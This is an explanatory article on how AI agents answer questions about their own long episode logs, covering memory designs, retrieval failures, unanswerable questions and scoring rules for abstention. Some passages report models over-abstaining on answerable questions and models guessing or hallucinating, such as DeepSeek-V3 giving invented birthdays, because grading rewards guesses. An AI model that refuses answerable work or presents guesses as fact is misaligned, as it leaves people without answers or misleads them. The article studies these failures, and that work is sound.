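# Answering questions about long agent episodes: recall, missing evidence and guessing

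## What an agent episode is and what can be asked about it

An AI agent is a system that works in steps. At each step it takes an action, such as opening a door, running a command or clicking a link, and gets back an observation, such as a camera image, a page of text or an error message. One continuous run of an agent is an episode (many papers say "trajectory"), and the complete log of the run is its record. An episode can last hundreds of steps, and the people who depend on the agent may ask about it afterwards, for example where it left the keys or whether the tests passed before it edited a file. A system that answers these questions has to tell which ones can be answered from the record and which can't.

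Write $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, $o_t$ for the observation that follows it, and $x$ for the task instruction. The record of an episode of $T$ steps is then

$$h_T = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_T, o_T).$$

The notation follows *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions about agents' logs from web browsing, programming, games and other work. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on games they have just played, puts the observation before the action and adds a reward. The order matters when someone asks where the agent was "at step 12", because the answer may differ before and after the action. *EMemBench*'s location questions for text games specify which moment they refer to.

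The agent observes only the part of the world's actual state, $s_t$, that its camera or screen shows. For example, if a mug moves while the robot is in another room, the state changes but no observation shows it.

Tests of this kind are often labelled "episodic memory". Psychologists use the term, which Endel Tulving coined in 1972, for a person's memory of events they lived through at a particular time and place. Remembering the mug you broke last Tuesday is episodic memory, while knowing that mugs hold coffee is semantic memory, or general knowledge. In agent tests, the term refers only to whether a system can answer questions about its own run. Li and colleagues say they are not suggesting that language-model agents remember the way people do.

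### A robot, a mug and six questions

Take a household robot on an errand of 18 steps, four of which matter.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Enter the kitchen | A red mug on the table |
| 7 | Move along the hallway | The bathroom door, closed |
| 12 | Put a book on the living-room shelf | The book on the shelf |
| 18 | Enter the kitchen | The table, no mug |

The other steps are movement along the hallway with nothing of interest in view. Afterwards someone asks the robot six things.

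| Question | What the record supports | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the mug at step 3? | On the kitchen table | Step 3 |
| What came after the first kitchen visit? | The hallway, past the closed bathroom door | Steps 3 to 7 |
| How often did you enter the kitchen? | Twice | Every step |
| Is the bathroom floor wet? | No answer: the door was closed | None |
| What colour was the vase on the table? | No answer: no vase appears | None |
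| Who moved the mug? | No name, only a time window | None for the name |

Evidence here means the smallest set of steps from which the answer follows, which Zhao and colleagues call the needle. For the mug at step 3, it is a single step. For the kitchen count, steps 3 and 18 show that the robot entered at least twice, but the answer "twice" also depends on every other step, since one more visit anywhere would make it three. Li and colleagues asked their agents the same kitchen question and found that answers to count questions come out too low as small omissions add up over a long run.

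The questions about the wet floor, the vase and the missing mug are all unanswerable, meaning that the answer does not follow from the record, but for different reasons. The bathroom floor exists and the question about it is fair, but the robot never had the floor in view. The question about the vase's colour is a false-premise question because it presupposes an object that appears nowhere in the record. The robot should challenge that premise rather than apologise for forgetting the colour. The premise of the mug question is mostly sound, since the mug was on the table and later wasn't, but the record doesn't show who took it. The robot can still say that the mug left the table between steps 3 and 18, and that it did not take the mug itself, because its own actions are all in the record. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) sorts the questions a robot should decline into five types,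 including unavailable information and false presupposition.

An abstention is a reply that gives no answer and says that the evidence is missing or the premise is wrong. "Probably one of the children" is a guess, even if it turns out to be right. Whether guessing improves the score depends on how the scoring treats errors.

Somebody might also tell the robot what happened. If Bob calls out at step 15 that he put the mug in the dishwasher, the robot can answer "who moved the mug?" by saying that Bob said he did. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of simulated households built around such cases, and a memory system that stores what the robot observed separately from what people reported. The system also grades each belief about the house. The belief that the mug is on the table is "fresh" right after step 3, becomes "stale" and later "uncertain" as events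 that could have affected the mug accumulate, and is "contradicted" when the robot sees the empty table at step 18. But if the mug disappears without the system registering any event that could have affected it, the belief stays "fresh" even though it is wrong.

### Where the format comes from

The practice of mixing unanswerable questions into a test comes from reading comprehension, where a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. Older datasets contained some unanswerable questions, mostly as noise (*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, 2021), and a few groups had generated others automatically. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang paid people to write them for *Know What You Don't Know* (2018). Their dataset, SQuAD 2.0, added 53,775 unanswerable questions to an existing dataset of Wikipedia passages.

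The question writers had to ask about things the paragraph mentions, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one passage on American wildlife law mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. A system that picks the nearest thing that looks like a name will answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

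The method made the dataset harder for systems. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried scored 85.8 on the original dataset, on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, but only 66.3 on the new one. On the new dataset, humans scored 89.5 and a program that abstained on every question scored 48.9. When systems and humans wrongly answered unanswerable questions, about half of their answers were the planted bait. These scores are from 2018 and out of date, but the method is still used. The vase question follows it, with "red" as the bait because the kitchen table did have a coloured object on it.

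A question can be mislabeled as unanswerable even when the text is a single paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of their unanswerable questions by hand and found that 7 had an answer. They also related the task to an older one in language processing, deciding whether a text entails a claim, contradicts it or is neutral about it. The robot's record contradicts any claim that the mug was still on the table at step 18, but it is neutral about who moved the mug.

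Benchmarks for agents do not always distinguish between events that never happened and facts the log doesn't record. Li and colleagues make their unanswerable questions by filling an ordinary template with something that never occurred in the episode, such as "At which step did you first gain 'sword'?" The expected reply is "not answerable". But the game log tracks the inventory, so "never" would be a correct and more informative answer. The same label would fit a question about a room the player never entered, which the log doesn't describe.

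### Three ways to come up empty

A SQuAD system can read the whole paragraph it is asked about, so an answer missing from its input was never in the paragraph. An agent at the end of a long run is often in a worse position, because it may no longer have the whole record to read.

One option is in-context reading, which puts the entire record into the model's prompt. The other is a memory system, which Zhao and colleagues describe as two operations. The first turns the record into a store, $m = \text{Build}(h_T)$. When a question $q$ arrives, the second picks out some of the stored pieces, $c = \text{Retrieve}(m, q)$, and the model answers from $q$ and $c$ alone. So the evidence can be missing from $c$ for three reasons:

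- **It was never observed.** The record $h_T$ does not contain it. The bathroom floor is the example.
- **It was not stored.** The record contained it, but the store does not. A summary such as "visited the kitchen, passed the bathroom, shelved a book" has lost the mug.
- **It was not retrieved.** The store contains it, but the search returned something else. A search for "mug, kitchen table" might bring back step 18, where the table is empty, and miss step 3.

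*MemFail* (2026) gives an example of a retrieval miss. A memory system receives the fact that Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. It is then asked whether she would write now, from a distant resort. The store has enough information to recover the hometown condition, but the search returns a vaguer note about "certain visits to places", and the model answers "maybe" when the correct answer is "no".

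In all three situations, the model gets retrieved text that doesn't contain the answer, but each calls for a different response. For the bathroom floor, the right reply is "I never saw it, the door was closed", and the agent has to go and look because no amount of searching will help. If a summary dropped the mug, "I never saw a mug" is false, but "I no longer have the details of that visit" is true, and anyone who still has the raw log can check it for the answer. If retrieval missed step 3, the system should search again before replying, using other words or the step number.

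An outside examiner can separate these cases. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *MemAudit* for assistants that help simulated users over many sessions. A fact about the user can get lost because the user never reveals it, the assistant doesn't write it down, or nothing retrieves it later. The examiner reads the entire store and then only what the normal search returns, to tell whether a fact was never written or the search can't find it. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) instead gives the model the right stored items or the original event. For a store of text chunks, supplying the right chunks raised accuracy from 0.53–0.56 to 0.88–0.95, so most of the loss came from the search. Stores of written notes lost more when the notes were written. Both methods need an examiner who knows where the answer is, and the agent doesn't know this.

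People can tell, to some extent, whether a question is unanswerable or they have forgotten the answer. Li and colleagues had human players answer questions about their own games, with one button for "not answerable" and another for "cannot remember". In the text games, players answering from memory left the question blank or pressed "cannot remember" 51.1% of the time. They wrongly marked another 9.0% of questions "not answerable", compared with 2.7% when they could consult the log. Li and colleagues think the players had forgotten that the events happened. That may be so, but the instructions for the memory round also told players to use "not answerable" when unsure, so some of the 9.0% may reflect uncertainty instead.

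The agents in the same study had no separate reply for evidence they had failed to find. One was asked which action came two steps after the first step whose stated reason contained the word "out". The log contained the answer, "north", but the search had returned only scattered steps. The model replied "not answerable" and explained that its snippets did not cover every step. It was right about the snippets, but the question could be answered from the full log.

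To choose between "I never saw it" and "I can't find it", a system needs some information about what its store contains. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, use the term "coverage judgment" for deciding, before retrieving anything, whether the store covers the question at all. Their experiments score a related judgment, whether the store contains something out of date that must be left out of the answer, as step 3 must be when someone asks where the mug is now. The models saw only a summary of a synthetic store, with counts and attribute names but no contents. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.73 with an accurate summary and 0.60 with the metadata that one real memory backend generates. The stronger Haiku 4.5 also fell, from 0.82 to 0.71, which suggests that a better model cannot fully make up for poor metadata.

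### "Did you see a cat?"

Suppose someone now asks the robot whether it saw a cat, and no step in the record mentions one. Should the robot answer "no" or "I can't tell"?

Database researchers have faced this problem since the 1970s. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes two ways of treating a missing fact. Under the open world assumption, only what can be proved from the data counts as an answer, so a missing fact stays unknown. Under the closed world assumption, a fact that can't be proved from the data is taken to be false. For example, if an airline timetable lists no Tuesday flight to Oslo, we conclude that there isn't one. People reason this way about themselves too. Most only children are sure they have no older brother because they would have heard about him.

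Unlike a timetable, a robot's record can't be assumed complete, so a flat "no" about the cat requires two conditions. First, any cat in view would have ended up in the record. This may not hold in systems that keep a caption in place of each image, since "kitchen, table, red mug" could be the caption of a picture with a cat under the table. Second, the light and camera angle were good enough to show a cat where the robot looked. If both conditions hold, "no, I didn't see one" is right.

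Answering "Was there a cat in the flat?" requires much more. The bathroom door was closed, and a cat could have entered the kitchen just after the robot left. The robot can infer "it did not happen" from "I did not observe it" only if it would have observed the event had it happened, which is rarely true for cats in a whole flat. The best answer is probably something like "I saw none in the kitchen, the hallway or the living room, and I didn't look in the bathroom."

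For other kinds of fact, the same record is complete. It lists everything the robot did and every room it entered, and the bathroom is not among them, so the correct answer to "Did you go into the bathroom?" is no. Answering "I can't tell" would be over-abstention, the error of declining a question that can be answered from the record. But the robot can't tell from the record whether anyone else went into the bathroom. Logicians call this a local closed world, in which a missing fact counts as false if someone has declared the record complete for that kind of fact, and as unknown otherwise. The kitchen count relied on this kind of completeness. The reply about the vase does too, since the robot can say "there was no vase" only if the whole tabletop was in view.

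Some language models have trouble with the mixed, or local, rule even when the rule is in the prompt. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) presents 320 small scenarios under the open, closed and local rules, changing only the rule for missing facts. In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval, but there is nothing in the text about approval. Under the local rule, the correct answer was "false" when the relevant kind of fact was declared complete. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 62% of these cases right and Mistral Medium 3.5 got 57%. Both got every case right where the answer should have stayed "unknown", so they erred towards caution. Llama 4 Scout got 4.5% of the "false" cases and 52% of the "unknown" cases right. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right, so models of this kind can do the task.

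The mistakes also affected decisions. When the task was to approve, deny or ask for more information, the two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more in 21% to 23% of the cases where the information they already had justified a denial. They did this even though the prompts listed which kinds of fact were complete. A household robot's log comes with no such list, so before the robot can answer "no" about the cat, its designer or the model itself has to work out what the camera and the log would have recorded.

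## How systems store an episode and find things in it again

In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, a memory system turns the record into a store, $m = \text{Build}(h_T)$, and selects parts of that store for a question, $c = \text{Retrieve}(m, q)$. Since the model answers from $q$ and $c$ alone, anything Build dropped or Retrieve didn't select can't affect the answer.

Build runs before anyone knows the question, so its designer has to decide which details will matter, and any detail it drops is lost unless someone kept the raw log. Retrieve runs after the question is known, and a system can search again if the first search goes badly. The designs below differ mostly in how much they leave to each operation.

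### Putting the whole record in the prompt

In-context reading skips both operations and sets $c = h_T$. This works well for the robot's 18-step errand because the model's input contains the full history. The history includes step 3, where the mug is on the table, and the model can count two kitchen visits from the list of actions. The model may still overlook something in the input.

Some records are too long to fit in the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Developers measure windows in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The longest record in AMA-Bench has about 997,000 tokens, while Qwen3-32B, one of the models Zhao and colleagues tested, takes 32,768. They set aside about 4,000 tokens for the answer, filled half of the remaining space from the start of the record and half from the end, and left out the middle. For the longest record, that keeps about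 3% of the text.

Suppose the robot's errand had run for thousands of steps and the middle had been cut in the same way. Step 3 would remain, so the model could still answer the mug question. But every kitchen visit in the middle would be missing, so its count would be too low. If nothing in the prompt marks the cut, the model has no way to detect that its count is incomplete.

### Searching chunks by word or by meaning

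The simplest memory system splits the record into chunks, for example one per step, and stores their text unchanged. This loses little information, so most of the risk is in the search.

The standard keyword method is BM25, which gives each chunk $d$ a score for the question $q$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar{L}\right)}$$

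Here $f(w,d)$ is how often the word $w$ occurs in the chunk, $|d|$ is the chunk's length, $\bar{L}$ is the average chunk length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. $\text{IDF}(w)$ is large for words that occur in few chunks, so "mug" counts for much more than "the". Each repeat of a word adds less to the score, and long chunks get a penalty because they are more likely to contain the query's words by chance.

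A person might ask, "Where was the mug at step 3?" The word "mug" occurs once in step 3 ("a red mug on the table") and once in step 18 ("the table, no mug"), so BM25 scores the two steps about equally. If each chunk begins with its step number, the "3" in the question ranks step 3 higher. If the person had asked about a "cup", BM25 would not have matched that word to either step. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval*, a 2022 book, gives the example of "automobile" and "vehicle", which BM25 does not treat as a match.

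Embedding search gets around this. A trained encoder $E$ turns every text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the question and the chunk:

$$s(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

The system returns the $k$ chunks with the highest scores. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes this as looking for the vectors closest to the question's vector. A question about a "cup" can now match a chunk that says "mug". But the method handles "no" and "not" badly. *BoolQuestions* (2024) tested it on questions containing "and", "or" and "not", and concluded that it can model what a text is about but not what a question rules out. Someone who asks "When was there no mug on the table?" may well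 get step 3 back.

Counting is hard for both methods because they usually return a fixed number of chunks. As Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) point out in *Beyond Top-K*, the search returns exactly $k$ chunks whether the question needs a single table cell or forty pages. With one chunk per step and $k = 5$, the search probably returns both of the robot's kitchen visits along with three irrelevant steps, and the model counts two visits. If the robot had gone in twelve times, at most five visits could reach the model, which might then answer "five".

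Cutting text into chunks also separates things that belong together. Tamang and colleagues worked with a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat, whose table headers give the unit as either lakh (100,000) or crore (10 million). The typical figure is 13 lines below its header. If a chunk boundary falls between them, the model gets the figure without its unit and could misread it by a factor of 100, with no sign that anything is missing. An agent's log has the same problem when one observation is a long web page. The step number and the address may end up in the first chunk and the price someone asks about in the fourth.

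In one pilot run, Tamang and colleagues asked for the difference between two figures 47 lines apart. The search never returned both, and the model correctly replied that it could not answer. The abstention was still needless, since both figures were in the report. They consider this the best case. In the worse case, the search returns a single plausible figure and the model bases its answer on it.

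### Why similarity search cannot report an absence

Written out, the rule for what an embedding search returns is

$$c=\{\,d\in m : \text{rank of } s(q,d)\le k\,\}.$$

Steps are selected by rank, so a search of any store that isn't empty returns something, even if nothing in the store is relevant. For example, searching the robot's store for the capital of Peru with $k = 5$ returns five steps of a household errand, and no value of $c$ indicates that the answer is missing.

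No vase appears in the record, but the closest chunk to "What colour was the vase on the table?" is very likely step 3, which mentions a red mug on the table. The people who wrote the unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0 had to make sure that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. A similarity search finds one without that effort, because it retrieves text that resembles the question. The model then receives "red" with no sign that the search failed.

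Keyword search does slightly better because a chunk that shares no words with the question scores zero, so a search for "vase" alone would return nothing. But the full question also contains "table", so BM25 would rank the same two kitchen steps highest.

A search can be allowed to return nothing by keeping only chunks that score above some threshold $\tau$ and treating an empty result as "not found". But the score measures how closely a chunk resembles the question, so the threshold can let through chunks that don't answer it and exclude ones that do. *Keep It InMind* (2026) gives an example of relevant information that didn't resemble the question. An assistant's memory system returned a user's tree-nut allergy when someone asked for it directly. When the user asked for a recommendation without mentioning allergies, the assistant suggested macarons, which are made with almonds. The allergy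 was still in the store, but a question about sweets doesn't look much like a sentence about allergies.

As an invented example, suppose the vase question scores 0.7 against step 3 and "Is there anything in the kitchen to drink coffee from?" scores 0.4. Any threshold low enough to retrieve the mug for the coffee question also retrieves it for the vase question. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests when assistants should not use stored facts about a user, found the same trade-off. Raising the threshold to 0.6 kept stray facts out of unrelated answers, but the assistants then failed almost every time a stored fact would have helped. A threshold can still be useful where questions and records share a vocabulary, but someone has to tune it, and it will still retrieve some irrelevant records and miss some relevant ones.

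### Facts and notes written by a model

Other systems have a language model rewrite the record before storing it. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for conversations. When a new pair of messages arrives, a model reads it together with a summary of the conversation and the last ten messages, and writes out the facts worth keeping. For each new fact, the system fetches the ten most similar facts in the store. The model then chooses whether to add the new fact, update an old one with extra detail, delete an old one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing because the new fact is already in the store.

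This makes sense for a user's profile, where an old address is no longer needed after someone moves from Paris to Rome. But questions about an episode are often about an old state. Suppose the system stores "the mug is on the kitchen table" at step 3. At step 18 it learns that there is no mug on the table, so the model deletes the contradicted fact. A search for "Where was the mug at step 3?" then finds nothing useful, and the agent may falsely say that it never saw a mug, or make up a location. The count of kitchen visits is also wrong. "The robot entered the kitchen" is already in the store when the robot enters a second time, so the model does nothing and the count stays at one.

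A memory system may also fail to store anything from an episode. When Zhao and colleagues gave Mem0 fifteen steps of a household log, with lines such as "You arrive at toilet 1", it extracted no facts. It extracted four from a short self-introduction by a man named John, who mentioned his job, his dog and his liking for pizza. With an empty store, a cautious model would abstain on every question, even those that a single line of the log answers.

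Chhikara and colleagues also describe a version that stores facts as a graph, in triplets such as (mug, is on, kitchen table). It marks an outdated triplet as invalid instead of removing it, so the graph still holds the mug's earlier position. One of its two search methods returns only triplets above a relevance threshold, so at least that method can return nothing.

A-MEM keeps more. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, took the idea from the Zettelkasten, a system of linked index cards. Each note contains the original text, a timestamp, keywords, tags and a one-sentence description, all but the first two written by a model. The system then

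1. computes a vector for the note from its text, keywords, tags and description;
2. finds the existing notes with the most similar vectors;
3. asks a model which of them to link to the new note;
4. lets the model rewrite the keywords, tags and descriptions of those older notes in the light of the new one.

Under this design, the robot's second kitchen visit gets its own note, and the text of step 3 stays as it was. But the timestamp is not part of the vector, and the keyword prompt includes an instruction to leave out times. Unless the note's text mentions "step 3", those words in the question don't help the search find the right note. The search will probably return both mug notes, and the answering model has to use their timestamps to tell them apart. A smaller risk is that, after step 18, the rewriting might change the first note's description to "a mug that later went missing from the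 kitchen", which is true but could mislead a model that was asked about step 3.

The kitchen count again depends on how many notes the system retrieves, which is ten by default. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) examined the released code and found that it calls a language model twice when writing a note but searches using only vectors and links. So the language model only helps organise the notes, and nothing checks whether the retrieved notes answer the question.

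### Keeping events apart and in order

Two newer designs try to preserve when something happened and what changed, which these rewrites tend to lose. In *S3Mem* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model turns each step into one or more units with eight fields: time, event, objects, location, change of state, relations to other units, source, and a pointer to the raw record. *S3Mem* prompts the model not to infer anything the record doesn't support and to leave a field empty when the information isn't there.

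At question time the system gathers a broad set of candidates by wording, time, shared objects and other cues. A small trained component, the router, then scores each candidate unit $m_i$:

$$p_{\text{sup}}(m_i\mid q)=\sigma\!\left(w_s^{\top}\phi(q,m_i)+b_s\right)$$

The vector $\phi$ lists features of the pair, such as shared words, matching objects and the position of the step. The router has learned a weight for each feature, and $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum into a probability that the unit supports the answer. A second score estimates whether the unit matches the event or state the question refers to, and a third whether two units are links in the same chain. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, the question is how many steps passed between a game character's water first dropping below 3 and its health first falling to 2 or lower. Answering it requires both step 147 and step 162.

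This helps with counting. In another example, the question is how often the agent executed "mix picture" between steps 1 and 39. Two units match, at steps 3 and 4, and the training labels mark both as evidence. A third unit, "mix door to kitchen", shares a word and a location with them but is a different action, so the router learns to reject it. The robot's two kitchen visits would likewise stay separate units. But if the router picks only the first visit, the model reads one visit and answers "once". Su and colleagues list such compact but incomplete selections among the system's failures. The pointer to the raw record doesn't help then, because the system retrieves nothing more after making its selection.

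AMA-Agent, which Zhao and colleagues built alongside their benchmark, can retrieve more information after its first search. During Build, a model reads each step together with the one before it, lists the objects involved, and records whether the environment or an object changed, with quotations as evidence. The system joins these states into a graph, with arrows from causes to effects and undirected links between states and the objects they involve.

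The system retrieves the five nodes most similar to the question, and a model chooses one of three replies. It can declare the evidence sufficient and answer, ask for neighbouring steps or a range of steps, or ask for a computation over the whole record. For "Where was the mug at step 3?" the first reply is probably enough. For the kitchen count, the model should choose the third. It then writes a short Python program that goes through the raw log and counts the steps whose action is "Enter the kitchen". The program prints 2, and it could also count 12 such steps because the limit on retrieved pieces doesn't apply. The count can still be wrong if the log sometimes has "go to kitchen" instead.

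### Separate pools, or plain files

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LongMemEval-V2*, had a larger job: questions about up to 500 earlier episodes of web agents working on the same sites. They propose two systems. AgentRunbook-R keeps three separate pools:

- **Raw states.** Each entry holds one moment of an episode with the moments just before and after it, plus a screenshot.
- **Events.** A model describes what changed between each pair of consecutive states.
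- **Notes.** A model writes two per episode, one on how to do the task and one on pitfalls and other lasting facts about the site.

A controlling model turns the question into search queries, with up to five for the raw states, one for the events and one for the notes, and skips any pool it considers irrelevant. Different questions need different pools. For example, one question is which page number to click to reach the oldest of 37 orders, shown ten to a page. The notes pool contains a note from an earlier episode that the oldest orders are on the last page, so the answer is page 4. Another question is about the text of a link in a banner that appears after a reply to a forum comment. For this question, searching the event pool finds the right moment.

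For the robot, a search of the raw states for "mug on kitchen table" should bring back step 3 with its picture. The search returns at most six raw states, which is too few to count a large number of visits. But every raw entry also contains the list of all actions in its episode, so the answering model can count kitchen visits from one entry if it is shown that list. The vase question is harder for this system because all three searches use embeddings, so they return their nearest items as usual, and the system passes them on without comment. Wu and colleagues think AgentRunbook-R doesn't help with false-premise questions because the retrieved evidence prompts the answering model to answer.

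AgentRunbook-C does little during Build beyond saving each episode as a file with its screenshots. At question time, it starts a coding agent (a model that can run commands and read files) and gives it written instructions, summaries of all the episodes, and a small script for opening a given step or searching an episode for a word. The coding agent writes a short note and selects up to 20 states, and a second model answers the question from those.

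Here the agent can answer the mug question by opening step 3, and the kitchen question by searching for "Enter the kitchen" and counting two hits. For the vase, a text search returns no matches, and the agent can open the screenshot from step 3 to see whether the whole tabletop was in view. Its instructions are to say clearly if the evidence contradicts the question's premise, and to include that evidence, so the second model receives a written warning along with the picture of the mug. One weakness is that the agent is also instructed to be quick and to start from a shortlist based on the summaries. If the summary of the right episode leaves out the detail, the agent may never open that file, and an empty search covers only the files it searched.

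### Searching again and checking what came back

Some of these systems address bad retrieval by looking at the first results and searching again. SimpleMem, another system that Zhao and colleagues tested, checks whether its results are complete and writes new queries to fill the gaps, for at most two rounds. AMA-Agent requests neighbouring steps. A second search can find the evidence for the mug question when the first returns only step 18. It can't help with the bathroom floor, which the robot never saw. Without a rule for stopping, the system will keep searching or settle for the best result it has found.

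The system has to check whether the memories it retrieves, taken together, determine the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) describes a search about someone's photography that returned only one of the two memories needed for the answer, along with several others about photography. The second memory fell just below the cutoff. Checking the relevance of each result separately would have missed the problem, because every result was relevant.

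AMA-Agent's prompt offers the options "sufficient", "need the graph" and "need code", but not "the record doesn't contain this". For the vase, the model would presumably choose "need code", which the prompt recommends when the retrieved steps lack the answer. The program would search the log for "vase" and print nothing. Whether the agent then answers "there was no vase" or falls back on the red mug depends on how the answering model interprets the empty output. A fourth option would be easy to add, but a model can't determine from only five retrieved steps whether the search missed the evidence or the record never contained it.

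A search through the whole raw record gives better grounds for concluding that something is absent. Tamang and colleagues built a tool that returns every line matching a pattern, with its line number, so an empty result applies to the entire document. That result can still be wrong. The Gujarat report contains 14,269 numbers with commas in them, and a model that searches for one of these without its commas finds no match. Their tool therefore strips out the commas before comparing. A household robot has a similar problem if it logs "jug with flowers" and is later asked about a vase. Before it reports that there was no vase, it should at least try a few other words and, if it kept the pictures, look at the table in them.

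## When guessing pays, and how answers and abstentions are scored

Someone asks the household robot where the mug was at step 3, and a search of its memory returns nothing about that step. "On the kitchen table" is still a sensible guess, because mugs are often there. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, the guess can raise the robot's score and can't lower it, while "I can't find that step" always earns nothing.

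### Why ordinary grading favours a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of grading keeps language models producing hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods. As an example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Their argument has four steps:

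1. Most of the influential tests give one point for a right answer, and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know".
2. On such a test, a guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ points on average, while an abstention earns 0.
3. Developers tune their models to do well on these tests.
4. The resulting models therefore guess when they are unsure.

When a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, a blind guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best reply under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

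For step 1, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine, including GPQA (science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs that either pass the tests or fail), give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades each reply on a scale of 1 to 10. They suspect that even there, "I don't know" could get a lower grade than a decent reply with some invented facts.

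Step 3 has the least evidence. The list of benchmarks shows how each one is scored, but not how much developers train towards them. Kalai and colleagues also reprint a result showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after the first stage of training, and less closely after reinforcement learning. So later training affected the model's confidence, but the result doesn't show that benchmark grading was the reason. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists grading as one of four sources of hallucination, alongside flawed training data, limits on what any program can compute, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy.

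Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for where the false statements come from in the first place. A model fresh from its first stage of training has learned to imitate a large body of text. They prove that its rate of false statements, $\text{err}$, satisfies

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta .$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often the same model errs when used to sort statements into valid and invalid. $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of invalid ones, which is small for birthdays because 364 dates are wrong for each one that is right. $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration, and ordinary training keeps it small. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also state false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the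 model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A mug's position on one particular errand is as arbitrary as a birthday, and it isn't in the training data. Without step 3, the model has only general knowledge to go on, such as where people tend to leave mugs. Better search would find step 3 more often, but this grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. Kalai and colleagues point out that their result therefore also covers models that search for documents.

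### Taking points off for errors

Their remedy is to take points off for errors and to tell the model how many. The prompt gives a threshold $t$ and asks for an answer only if the model is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ should then answer when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0 .$$

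Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, and cancelling the $pt$ terms leaves $p>t$. The penalty for an error is 1 point at $t=0.5$, 3 points at $t=0.75$ (the paper prints 2, which appears to be a slip), and 9 points at $t=0.9$. Setting $t=0$ gives ordinary grading.

The decision rule is much older than language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to Chow, who wrote in 1970 that the best rule is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalties. Some school exams have used such penalties too, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt, and doing so in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench rather than in special tests for hallucination. One model can then adjust to both harsh and lenient grading. Without a stated threshold, no single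 model is best, because a cautious model does well under harsh grading and a bold one does well under lenient grading.

Other papers use the same rule on different scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. With a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. A 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, as Moon describes it, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for an abstention. These scales differ only by a constant factor and shift, so the best decision is the same on each.

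*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, describes an experiment with a method that asks a model the same question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the method produced fewer false answers to short factual questions, but also fewer right ones. It raised the models' net scores when the prompt stated a scoring rule with credit for abstaining, and lowered them when the prompt stated no rule. A developer who looked only at the scores without a stated rule would probably drop the method.

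The notes also discuss a simpler scheme that Anthropic used in 2026, which gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Here $t=0.5$, so guessing still raises a model's expected score whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong. That may be fine for a trivia question, but a hospital that needs a patient's date of birth to confirm a treatment would want a much higher threshold. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally match the real harm, but they consider this impractical and think a somewhat arbitrary threshold still works as long as the prompt states it.

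### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The rule supplies an incentive, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out, it doesn't provide the model's actual chance of being right. The model also has to act on its estimate of that chance, and several experiments suggest that many models don't.

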